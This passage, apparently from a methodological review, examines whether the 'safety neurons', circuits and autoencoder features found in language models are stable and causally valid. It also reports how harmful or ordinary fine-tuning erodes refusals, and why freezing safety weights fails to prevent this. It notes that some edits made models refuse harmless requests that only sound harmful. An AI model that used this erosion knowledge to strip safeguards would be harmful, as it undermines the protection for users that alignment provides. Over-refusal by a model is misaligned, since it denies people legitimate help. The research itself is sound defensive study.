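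Li and colleagues describe their results as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, and do not deny that the methods work in particular settings. If several sets of neurons would serve equally well for safety tuning, a method could return a different set each time and still succeed with all of them. They also suggest that a safety region may exist without a precise boundary, which would fit a pattern where some neurons are selected every time and others vary. Their tests used mostly English datasets and models of at most 13 billion parameters.

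### Tests with other scores

The overlap of more than 95 percent that Chen and colleagues reported was across five training runs, so it doesn't show whether new prompts would lead to the same neurons. They also repeated their search with different prompt datasets, but compared the resulting neurons by the effect of patching them. Neurons found with similar kinds of prompts had similar effects. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the neurons, but two sets can have the same effect without sharing many neurons, just as breast cancer classifiers classified patients similarly while using different gene lists.

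Behrouzi and colleagues come closer to the plain contrast because they use harmful and harmless prompts, but they select neurons by probe weights. They report high overlap between the neurons found with different harmful datasets. However, their harmless prompts come from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions. If the harmless prompts stay the same while the harmful ones change, the probe weights can still reflect differences between reasoning questions and short requests. A stricter test would change both sets of prompts.

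Work outside safety gives some idea of how many prompts a stable ranking needs. *RACE* (2026) ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B using 378 programming problems, then repeated the ranking with smaller subsets. For the top 1 percent of MLP neurons, the Jaccard index with the full ranking was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50, 0.82 with 100 and above 0.89 with 200 or more. The subsets were part of the full collection, so the index had to approach 1 as they grew, and two separate samples of 200 problems would agree less.

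Even when a set of units is stable within one source, it can have little in common with the set from another source. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish machine-written from human text, and found a stable set for each of several text generators. The average Jaccard index between pairs of these sets was 0.073. That is about 24 times what chance would produce, but two sets of equal size with that index would share only about 14 percent of their neurons. When sets are small, their overlap can be many times the chance level even though almost all of their members differ. For three pairs of generators, each made up of a base model and an instruction-tuned one, the two sets had no neurons in common.

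### Neurons shared between languages

Translating a request changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so neurons that respond to harmfulness in general should be selected again in another language. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the safety neurons selected in different languages typically overlapped by less than 30 percent. *Who Transfers Safety?* focuses on the neurons that English shares with languages including Chinese, Thai, Bengali and Nepali, and finds that these shared safety neurons make up less than 0.3 percent of the neurons it examined.

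The two results are compatible, and the small percentage is little evidence about either. If two lists each contain 3 percent of the neurons and overlap by more than 90 percent, subtracting one from the other leaves less than 0.3 percent of the neurons before any comparison between languages. To judge whether safety neurons are mostly shared, readers need the shared number as a proportion of each language's own safety neurons.

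The shared neurons seem to contribute to refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, switching them off weakened refusals in the other languages more than switching off random neurons did. The model was also safer in languages that shared more neurons with English. That relation could simply reflect how well the model handles each language, since a model that handles Nepali poorly, for example, is less likely to identify a harmful request in it.

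*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also reports moderate overlap between the safety neurons found in different languages. Intervening on neurons found in one language improved safety in others without a new search. As in Chen's patching results, the effect of the intervention transferred more than the set of selected neurons did.

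### Circuits on resampled and reworded prompts

Researchers have studied resampling more carefully for circuits. To score a connection between two parts of the model, they measure how the model's answer changes when that connection carries an activation from an altered prompt. They then average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages, much as in top-k selection.

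Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in three small models on three tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They used a fast approximation called EAP-IG and varied the prompts in three ways. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Source of new prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
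| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The researchers take the bootstrap figure as a sign that the results depend heavily on the sample. Since resampling can make a method look less stable than it is, the index of 0.79 is probably a better estimate of the overlap to expect with a fresh dataset. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 88 percent of their connections. The paraphrase figure is not quite comparable with the others, because it leaves out the verb task.

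Some of the variation comes from the model itself and would remain even with a perfect measurement. The team calculated exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With the fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over more prompts reduces the uncertainty from both sources. If the standard deviation equals the average, 100 independent prompts bring the standard error down to 10 percent of the average. That is enough to separate a strong connection from a weak one, but not to rank two connections of nearly equal strength.

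Changing the settings had a much larger effect than changing the prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the Jaccard index between circuits found with different settings fell as low as 0.086 on one task and 0.071 on another. These circuits are tiny, so the figures are coarse. Judging from the sizes, the circuits behind the 0.071 had nine and six connections, with one in common. Still, two researchers who used the same prompts and different but reasonable settings could have found almost entirely different circuits.

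In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variance that a single stability figure can combine. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes with new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the same task is worded differently. Sample-wise variance is how much a circuit's accuracy in reproducing the model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt.

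They reduce the first with a better score. Both their method, CEAP, and EAP-IG move from the altered prompt to the original one in $K$ small steps and measure the gradient $g_k$ at each step, meaning how strongly the answer depends on an activation $a$ at that point. The two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

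EAP-IG weights every step equally, whereas CEAP weights each step by how far the activation moved during it. Suppose the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 2, all in the second step. The rise has no effect on the answer. CEAP gives a score of 0, but EAP-IG gives 1.

Researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. So some of the instability comes from a noisy score, and researchers can reduce it without collecting more prompts.

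Sample-wise variance was mostly not a serious problem, because the usual measure can be very large even when the circuit's error is small. The measure divides that error by the size of the model's own response to the change of prompt, and that response is sometimes almost zero. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the error is only 0.20, but the measure is 20.

The variance that comes from rephrasing prompts is the serious problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits grouped by template. On the verb task in GPT-2 small, there were two groups, and circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can list every template. Models trained to have very few nonzero weights did not clearly solve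 the problem, because their circuits overlapped more across different tasks as well as across templates.

This result need not contradict the index of 0.799 for paraphrases, because the two studies compare different things. Wu's team compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux's team averaged each circuit over a whole dataset. An average over many templates can be stable even if each template uses its own connections, provided the mixture of templates stays about the same. Similarly, a list of safety units averaged over many kinds of harmful request could reappear with new prompts from the same collection, but change with a collection that had more requests about fraud and fewer about weapons, or that worded the same requests differently.

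## Do the same units survive new seeds, retraining and fine-tuning?

Researchers often report that their units are stable across random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so what this result means depends on what the generator controlled. It may have determined which prompts were sampled, the subject of the previous section. It may have controlled a random step in the scoring method, such as setting a probe's starting weights. Or it may have determined the model's own starting weights or the order of its training data.

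Agreement is easiest to achieve when only the scoring method's seed changes. A plain mean difference involves no randomness, so two runs on the same prompts always return identical lists, even if those lists contain units like B in the toy case, which depended on a single prompt.

### Forty seeds, one set of images

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 between the sets of neurons selected with different seeds. These are the neurons that an image classifier needs to recognize a class, such as crocodiles. The method deletes each example image with probability 0.6, selects the top-scoring neurons using the remaining images, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the neurons that, with high confidence, are selected more than 95 percent of the time. The procedure was run with 40 seeds on each of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large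 collection of labelled photographs. Even in the ten least stable classes, every pair of runs had an index above 0.95.

The seeds changed only which images each repetition deleted, so all 40 runs estimated the same selection probabilities from the same images. If a neuron's true selection probability is 0.95, its estimate from 1,000 repetitions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so only neurons very close to the cut-off should be selected in some runs and not in others. As with bootstrap lists drawn from a single pool of prompts, agreement between the runs is no evidence that new data would lead to the same neurons.

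The method does come with a guarantee about small changes to the data. If someone replaces one image, the 60 percent of repetitions that delete that image are unaffected. A neuron's selection probability can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95 percent to above 55, which is still a majority. With two replaced images only 36 percent of repetitions are certain to be unaffected, and the majority is no longer safe. In general, for deletion probability $p$ and cut-off $\tau$, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

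$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For images, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers one change, while a fresh sample of 50 images would amount to 50. A neuron at 55 percent would also fall below the method's 95 percent cut-off, so a repeat of the procedure could leave it out after even one change. In GPT-2 small, where larger sets of prompts were available, deleting 99 percent of them in each repetition extended the guarantee to 59 changes.

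Anani and colleagues also repeated the search on different image collections, a much better test of replication. Their circuits generally had a higher median overlap with those found on ImageNet than ordinary top-k circuits did, although both kinds varied widely on one collection.

### Why neuron numbers don't carry over

Training a model again from new starting weights creates a different problem. The order of the neurons in an MLP layer is arbitrary. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the entries of a list. If someone shuffles the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ in the same way, and the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ to match, the layer's output doesn't change:

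$$W_{\text{down}}P^{\top}\big(\sigma(PW_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot PW_{\text{up}}\,x\big) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The equation holds because $\sigma$ and $\odot$ act on each entry separately, so shuffling before or after them gives the same list, and $P^{\top}$ undoes the shuffle. Nothing in training favours one order over another, so neuron 4,127 in one model is no more likely to match neuron 4,127 in a model trained from another seed than to match any other neuron in the same layer. If two models the size of Llama-2-7B learned exactly the same neurons in different orders, their lists of 1,000 safety neurons, spread evenly over the layers, would have about three neuron numbers in common.

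This is consistent with the overlap of more than 95 percent that Chen and colleagues found across five training runs, because all five runs started from the same instruction-tuned model, so every neuron kept its position. The result doesn't show that a model trained from scratch would have similar neurons.

### Matching units by what they do

To compare separately trained models, a researcher has to pair units by behaviour. One way is to run the same text through both models and find the neuron in model B whose activations correlate best with those of a given neuron in model A. This is another top-k selection, with $k = 1$. With 400 independent prompts and 11,008 candidate neurons in a layer, the best correlation would average about 0.19 even if no neuron in B were related to the one in A.

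Matching on the harmful and harmless prompts themselves is worse, because the contrast alone makes safety units look alike. If two units each have a $d$ of 2 and are otherwise unrelated, their activations over an equal mix of the two classes have a correlation of 0.5. A fairer comparison would go as follows:

1. Match units on ordinary text, without using the labels "harmful" and "harmless".
2. Decide how high a correlation must be by matching against a null, such as a random rotation of the other model's neurons.
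3. Run the contrast separately in each model.
4. Count how many selected units in A have a counterpart that the search also selected in B, and do the same for layer-matched random controls.

The number of units selected again should be divided both by the number that could be tested and by the number originally selected. Suppose the search selects 1,000 units in A, 50 of them have a convincing counterpart in B, and the search in B selects 40 of those counterparts. Then the search has reselected 80 percent of the units that the researcher could test, but only 4 percent of the original list.

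Such low numbers of counterparts are realistic. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens of text in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. If safety neurons are no more universal than others, at least 950 in a list of 1,000 would have no counterpart.

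### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful units than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether these units have the same problem by changing only the seed, keeping the language model, the data and the data order fixed. Because both autoencoders read activations from the same model, the researchers could compare features by direction instead of by behaviour. They paired features one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the directions that activate the features and once using the directions that the features write. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

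Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30 percent of their roughly 131,000 features. Smaller autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent, but across nine of them, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one. Features counted as shared if their cosine similarity reached 0.7. This is well above chance, since the best match among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.07. Overlap was higher with smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older type of activation function.

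Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so being able to label a feature "requests about weapons" doesn't mean it would appear in another autoencoder. Features that fired often were the most likely to appear in every autoencoder, and the rarest tended to appear in only one. A feature for dangerous requests probably fires rarely on ordinary web text, so it may be less stable than average.

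*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature has a similar counterpart in another autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Different autoencoders often found the same small subspace but divided it into different features, so the unstable features were not just noise.

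A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No pair has a cosine above 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule they share no features. Yet both sets span the same space, so they can represent the same activations. If a safety feature fails to replicate, then, the information may have disappeared, or the second autoencoder may only have divided it differently. Comparing subspaces as well as features would distinguish the two cases.

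### Two tests for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning keeps the numbering of units, so they don't need to be matched between models. A researcher can rerun the contrast on the fine-tuned model and compare the new list with the old one, or keep the old list and measure whether those units still respond to harmful prompts and still affect refusals. The two tests can give opposite answers, as in this invented example with a top-2 selection. The numbers are mean differences.

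| Unit | Original model | Fine-tuned model X | Fine-tuned model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.0** | 2.0 | **0.20** |
| B | **1.8** | 1.8 | **0.18** |
| C | 0.6 | **2.6** | 0.06 |
| D | 0.4 | **2.3** | 0.04 |

In model X, the search selects units C and D. Neither was on the original list, which contained A and B, so the overlap is zero even though A and B respond exactly as before. In model Y, the search selects A and B again, giving complete overlap, but their response has fallen by 90 percent.

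Even if A and B respond as they did before fine-tuning, later layers may have stopped using their signal. To test whether A and B still matter, the researcher has to intervene on them again in the fine-tuned model and compare the effect with that of intervening on random units from the same layers.

### Following neurons through 600 harmful updates

The November 2026 study *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* followed a fixed set of neurons in each of five models that can write code. Tian, Li and colleagues trained probes on 1,200 harmful and 1,200 benign requests and used the probe weights to select between 1,498 and 4,524 neurons per model. They then fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, in two passes (600 updates), and measured the same neurons on 48 other harmful requests.

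The study reports that harmful fine-tuning suppressed 43.7 to 55.2 percent of the neurons. It counted a neuron as suppressed if its activation on harmful requests fell by any amount. The percentages don't measure how far activations fell, whether the difference from harmless requests shrank, whether a new search would select the same neurons or whether the neurons still affected refusals. In four of the five models, activation fell in fewer than half of the neurons. If fine-tuning had raised or lowered each neuron's activation at random, it would have fallen in about half of them, and the study reports no control neurons for comparison. The description of the result as "extensive activation attenuation" is therefore hard to justify.

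A related figure has a similar problem. Between 63.4 and 76.7 percent of the suppressed neurons were more active when the researchers used their defence, SafeHold, during the same fine-tuning than without it. If training with and without the defence each moved activations up or down at random, independently and by similar amounts, this figure would be 75 percent even if no safety neurons recovered. Half of the neurons that fell without the defence would rise with it, and half of the rest would fall by less. SafeHold did greatly reduce harmful replies, from an average of 95 to 23 percent across three benchmarks, but the neuron counts are weak evidence that these neurons were responsible.

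In three of the study's models, new probes on late layers still separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly after harmful fine-tuning (AUC above 0.97), even though the models complied with about 97 to 98 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark. A contrast could therefore keep finding units that respond to harm in a model that has almost stopped refusing. The study does not show whether these would be the same units as before fine-tuning, because it used newly trained probes for each version of the model.

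In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues ran a causal test on a fixed set of positions. They selected safety-critical entries in the add-on weights of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned the model on data that included 5 percent harmful examples, and then replaced the selected entries in the most altered layers with those from a safer reference model. The share of harmful replies fell from 56.6 to 20.4 percent, but only to 46.1 percent when they replaced randomly chosen entries, so the choice of positions mattered. However, they had made the reference model by extending the original model's changes from safety training beyond where training had stopped. On another task, transplants left 44.4 percent of replies harmful without this extension and 29.9 percent with it, so part of the benefit came from adding safety rather than from repairing the original units.

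### Does freezing the units protect a model?

Freezing safety units during fine-tuning can preserve refusals only if the refusals don't also depend on other units. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Llama-2-7B-Chat by freezing the highest-scoring safety weights and fine-tuning the rest on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Even harmless instructions like these can weaken refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

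| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only when fine-tuning used ten examples, and the largest benefit required freezing two thirds of the model's weights. That benefit may not depend on freezing safety weights, because freezing a random two thirds would also limit what ten examples can change. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. Yi and colleagues cite the finding, and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes what appears to be the same result, but neither tests it again.

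Zhao and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They gave extra safety training only to safety neurons that were not also "foundation neurons", which the same method selects using Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the extra training limited the later rise in successful attacks to 26 percent, compared with 41 percent without it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 41 and 79 percent. Giving the extra training to all safety neurons helped much less (38 percent in Llama and 72 percent in Mistral). Accuracy on the maths problems was nearly the same in every case.

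These results don't really conflict, because Zhao and colleagues, by their own description, froze nothing during the maths training. They froze the other neurons only earlier, while training the safety neurons. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) nevertheless lists a 2025 paper by Zhao and others, apparently this one, among methods that preserve safety by freezing critical parameters. The two experiments also used different training data and ways of selecting units. A direct test would compare fine-tuning one model on one dataset with the selected units frozen, with layer-matched random controls frozen, and with nothing frozen.

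Freezing a neuron's weights does not fix its activations, because earlier layers can still change its inputs. Later layers can also change how they use its output. The failure in Wei's experiment is therefore strong evidence against freezing as a defence, but only weak evidence that the original search picked the wrong weights. Those weights may have been essential for refusal before fine-tuning, and the model may have learned to comply by changing other weights.

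*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tries to use this flexibility. Its method selects neurons by mean activation difference, freezes them and gradually removes them during further training, so that other parts of the model have to take over the safety behaviour. If this works, the location of safety units depends on a model's training history, and a search after such training should find different units.

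### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

Freezing and similar defences would work best if fine-tuning for ordinary tasks and training for safety changed different parts of a model. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-aligned version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change inside the subspace.

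The subspace contained about the same share of the change from maths fine-tuning as of the change from harmful fine-tuning, and no more than random subspaces did. However, changes inside it had larger effects than equally large changes in random directions. They improved maths more, and they also made the harmful model more harmful. When the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture with 20 percent harmful data and removed the part of the change inside the subspace, both harmfulness and maths accuracy fell. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions affect learning in general.

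They also compared the main directions of the different changes with each other. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces with $k_V$ and $k_W$ dimensions, the overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random subspaces of 100 dimensions in a space of 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.02. All the changes overlapped more than chance would predict, but harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with maths fine-tuning than with safety alignment. A dedicated safety subspace should have produced the reverse, since alignment and harmful training push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

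The test on activations is weaker. Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations for maths prompts with those for two sets of harmful prompts and found that the harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths. But the overlap measure ignores where along a direction the activations lie. If every harmful prompt sat at +1 on some axis and every harmless prompt at −1, both sets would span the same line and have an overlap of 1, although a single threshold would separate them perfectly. So the result is compatible with accurate harmfulness probes and with single units whose mean activation differs greatly between harmful and harmless prompts.

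The evidence from weights bears more directly on freezing, because a set of neurons used only for safety would itself form a safety subspace. Proving that no such subspace exists would rule out such a set, but Ponkshe and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. They tested the largest directions of change, and a small group of safety neurons could lie outside them. Still, their results suggest why fine-tuning on harmless maths problems can erode refusals, and why Zhao and colleagues found too few safety neurons that ordinary text didn't also need.

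## Is a stable set the right set?

A search can select the same units with new prompts and seeds and still select the wrong ones. Statisticians call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. For example, a bathroom scale can give reliable readings, but they are not a valid measure of height.

Suppose each unit's score is a true value plus independent sampling error. The score's reliability is the share of its variance across units that comes from the true values. This share is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\text{SE}^2)$, the same fraction by which the normal model multiplies each estimate. It is also the expected correlation between the scores from two independent samples of prompts. The score's correlation with any other property of the units, such as their causal importance, can't exceed the square root of the reliability. A reliability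 of one third therefore limits that correlation to 0.58. But even with a reliability of 1, the score may have no relation to causal importance.

### Stable rankings that fail a causal test

Eswar and colleagues tested whether stable scores identify the units that matter. Their units are rows of weight matrices, about 1.4 million of them in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero removes that number.

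For each scoring method, they zeroed the lowest-scoring 30 percent of rows and measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. They then repeated the test with the highest-scoring 30 percent. If the scores are valid, perplexity should be low in the first test and high in the second. They call the difference the validity gap.

The scores included mean activation, Wanda and two attribution methods, which trace the model's output back to the parts that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the layers, dividing the output among the units of each. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the output's sensitivity over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. To measure stability, the researchers compared the ranking from 8 Wikipedia passages with the ranking from 128.

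| Score | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 passages | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 passages as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranked lowest destroyed the model, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before editing. LRP was the least stable method and had the largest validity gap.

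The gap is a poor summary, though. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,256, so a model is already broken at one million, and the further rise to eight million means little. In Qwen3-8B, mean activation had a larger gap than LRP (311 million against 37 million), even though removing its lowest-ranked rows, which should matter least, gave a perplexity of 65,913, compared with 724 for LRP. The damage from removing the lowest-ranked rows is more informative, and by that measure mean activation failed in both models.

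The attribution methods also had an advantage. They score rows by their effect on next-token prediction, which is what perplexity measures.

Changing the text gave a similar result. When the researchers scored the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of Wikipedia, the lowest 30 percent by mean activation barely changed (a Jaccard index of 0.94). The LRP set changed more (0.65), but the perplexity after removing it was about the same, 732 with C4 and 830 with Wikipedia.

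### Why this doesn't settle the case of mean differences

The audit measured stability on ordinary text, and its smaller samples were subsets of the largest one, so it doesn't show how a ranking would change between two separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The mean activation it tested was also an average of absolute values, with nothing subtracted.

Such a score is easy to reproduce because some units activate much more strongly than others on any text. Suppose the units' average activations have a standard deviation of 1, and each average has an error of 0.1. The reliability is then 0.99. A mean difference cancels each unit's usual activation. If the true differences have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and each has an error of 0.14 because it combines two averages, the reliability falls to about one third.

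A harmful-minus-harmless ranking could thus be far less stable than the audit's mean activation ranking. It might also be more valid, but the audit provides no evidence either way.

### Installing refusal

In a second test, Eswar and colleagues checked whether the scores could find rows relevant to refusal. They used 64 pairs of harmful and matched harmless requests in each of five categories: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. They scored each row by how differently it affected the start of the model's reply to the two kinds of request, with a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text. Then they zeroed the highest-scoring rows to make the model refuse harmful requests more often.

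In LLaMA-3.1-8B, edits based on LRP, IG or both raised the refusal rate on harmful requests about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent. The unedited model refused 49 percent of the hate requests. The edited models refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless requests. Edits based on mean activation, again computed without contrasting harmful and harmless requests, failed this test too, because they made the model refuse less often.

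The edits were less specific than they appeared on the matched requests. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. The edits may therefore have made the model more sensitive to alarming words as well as to harm. For hate and crime, the model's accuracy on school maths problems also fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the LRP edit had to zero 10 percent of all rows, and the model could no longer solve any of the maths problems.

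The researchers compared each LRP edit with three layer-matched random controls to check whether the particular rows mattered or only their layers.

| Category | Rows zeroed | Refusal rate, LRP rows | Average of three controls | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 39% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 36% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
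| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The differences are large, but the medical and legal comparisons are probably unfair because only the LRP edits avoided rows that matter for ordinary text. In the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, zeroing a random 10 percent of rows raised perplexity from 16.5 to about 11,400, and a model in that state can't produce a coherent refusal. A better control would draw random rows from those with a similarly small effect on ordinary text. The hate, crime and adult comparisons are more convincing because those edits zeroed at most 2 percent of rows.

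The researchers also chose the settings for each LRP edit from 36 combinations, favouring those with the most refusals, and reused those settings for the controls. This gives LRP some advantage from the winner's curse, but hardly enough to explain differences of 46 to 77 points.

### How many random controls?

The p-value formula for shuffled labels, $(b+1)/(B+1)$, also applies here, where $B$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is the number of those with an effect at least as large as the selected set's. With three random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25, however large the selected set's effect, and it takes at least 99 to reach 0.01.

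The last column of the table gives the chance that a set passes a test at the 5 percent level if its effect is larger than that of 99 percent of all possible random sets.

| Random controls | Lowest possible p-value | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | none |
| 19 | 0.05 | 83% |
| 99 | 0.01 | over 99% |
| 999 | 0.001 | almost certain |

Researchers can get a smaller p-value from three controls by assuming that the effects of random sets are normally distributed. For the hate edit, a t-test would then give a p-value of 0.02 at best, but three values are too few to check the assumption. Researchers can also combine the five categories. If the categories were independent, the selected set would rank first out of four in all five by chance with a probability of about 0.001. However, the categories aren't independent, because their selected rows overlap.

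Most of the work in running extra controls is generating replies, and a researcher can reduce it by using fewer prompts per control. Three controls with 500 prompts each require 1,500 replies, and 99 controls with 100 prompts each require 9,900. The second design measures each control less precisely but shows much better how random sets vary.

### Different rows with the same effect

LRP and IG both installed refusal, but with mostly different rows. In every model and category, the top 1 percent of rows by each method had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06, which means the two lists shared 6 to 11 percent of their rows. Chance would give an index of about 0.005.

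Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are each enough to produce it. Suppose 100 units each push the model one point toward refusing, and it refuses at 20 points. Any 20 of these units are then enough to cause refusal. Two sets of 20 chosen at random from the 100 share four units on average, a Jaccard index of 0.11, even though every unit in both sets contributes to refusal.

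The audit shows that a set is sufficient to install refusal and that random rows from the same layers are not, but the paper doesn't claim that any set is necessary or unique. Sufficiency is enough for editing a model, but not for claiming that refusal is localized in that set.

Changing the scoring method can also alter a list more than changing the harm category does. With LRP in Qwen3-8B, the top rows for hate and crime had a Jaccard index of 0.45, and those for medical and legal requests had an index of 0.29. Between these two groups, the index was at most 0.13. The same grouping appeared in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but more weakly. For hate alone, however, the LRP and IG lists in Qwen3-8B had an index of only 0.05, far below the 0.45 between hate and crime with LRP.

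The grouping may reflect kinds of harm that the model treats alike, or just shared vocabulary. The paper predicts that one set of rows selected on hate and crime together would install refusal for both, but leaves the test to future work.

### Noise or several valid answers?

Low overlap could also mean that both lists are mostly noise, with a few useful units in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related distinction between estimation error, which better statistical practice can reduce, and non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If several pathways in a model are each sufficient for a behaviour, more prompts won't single out one of them. The paper recommends more targeted interventions instead.

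Two experiments would help to separate noise from redundancy.

| Experiment | Expected result if the differences are noise | Expected result if several sets are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Run both methods on two large, independent samples of prompts | The lists converge, both within and between methods | Each method's own list settles, but the two methods still disagree |
| Remove the units that the lists share, then test the rest of each list | The rest do no better than layer-matched random controls | The rest do better than the controls |

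The first experiment is useful for measuring noise. If LRP's list agreed no better with a second LRP list than with the IG list, noise could explain all of the disagreement between LRP and IG. The experiment is not enough alone, because two methods could also disagree permanently if one of them were wrong.

Testing a mixture of the two sets would show what kind of redundancy the model has. In the example with 100 units, ten units from one set and ten different units from the other would work as well as either complete set. If each set were instead a separate mechanism whose parts depend on one another, the mixture would fail.

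For refusal, these data are missing. The audit selected each list once, from 64 pairs, and didn't test the lists without their shared rows. Those shared rows, 6 to 11 percent of the total, are unlikely to account for the whole effect of both edits, but the published results don't rule this out.

The evidence is better for a simpler behaviour, copying a word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched for the circuits behind this behaviour in five Pythia models. They used words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, with three independent samples of prompts for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections selected for a condition appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet a circuit found on one sample was about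 as accurate on another sample's prompts as on its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

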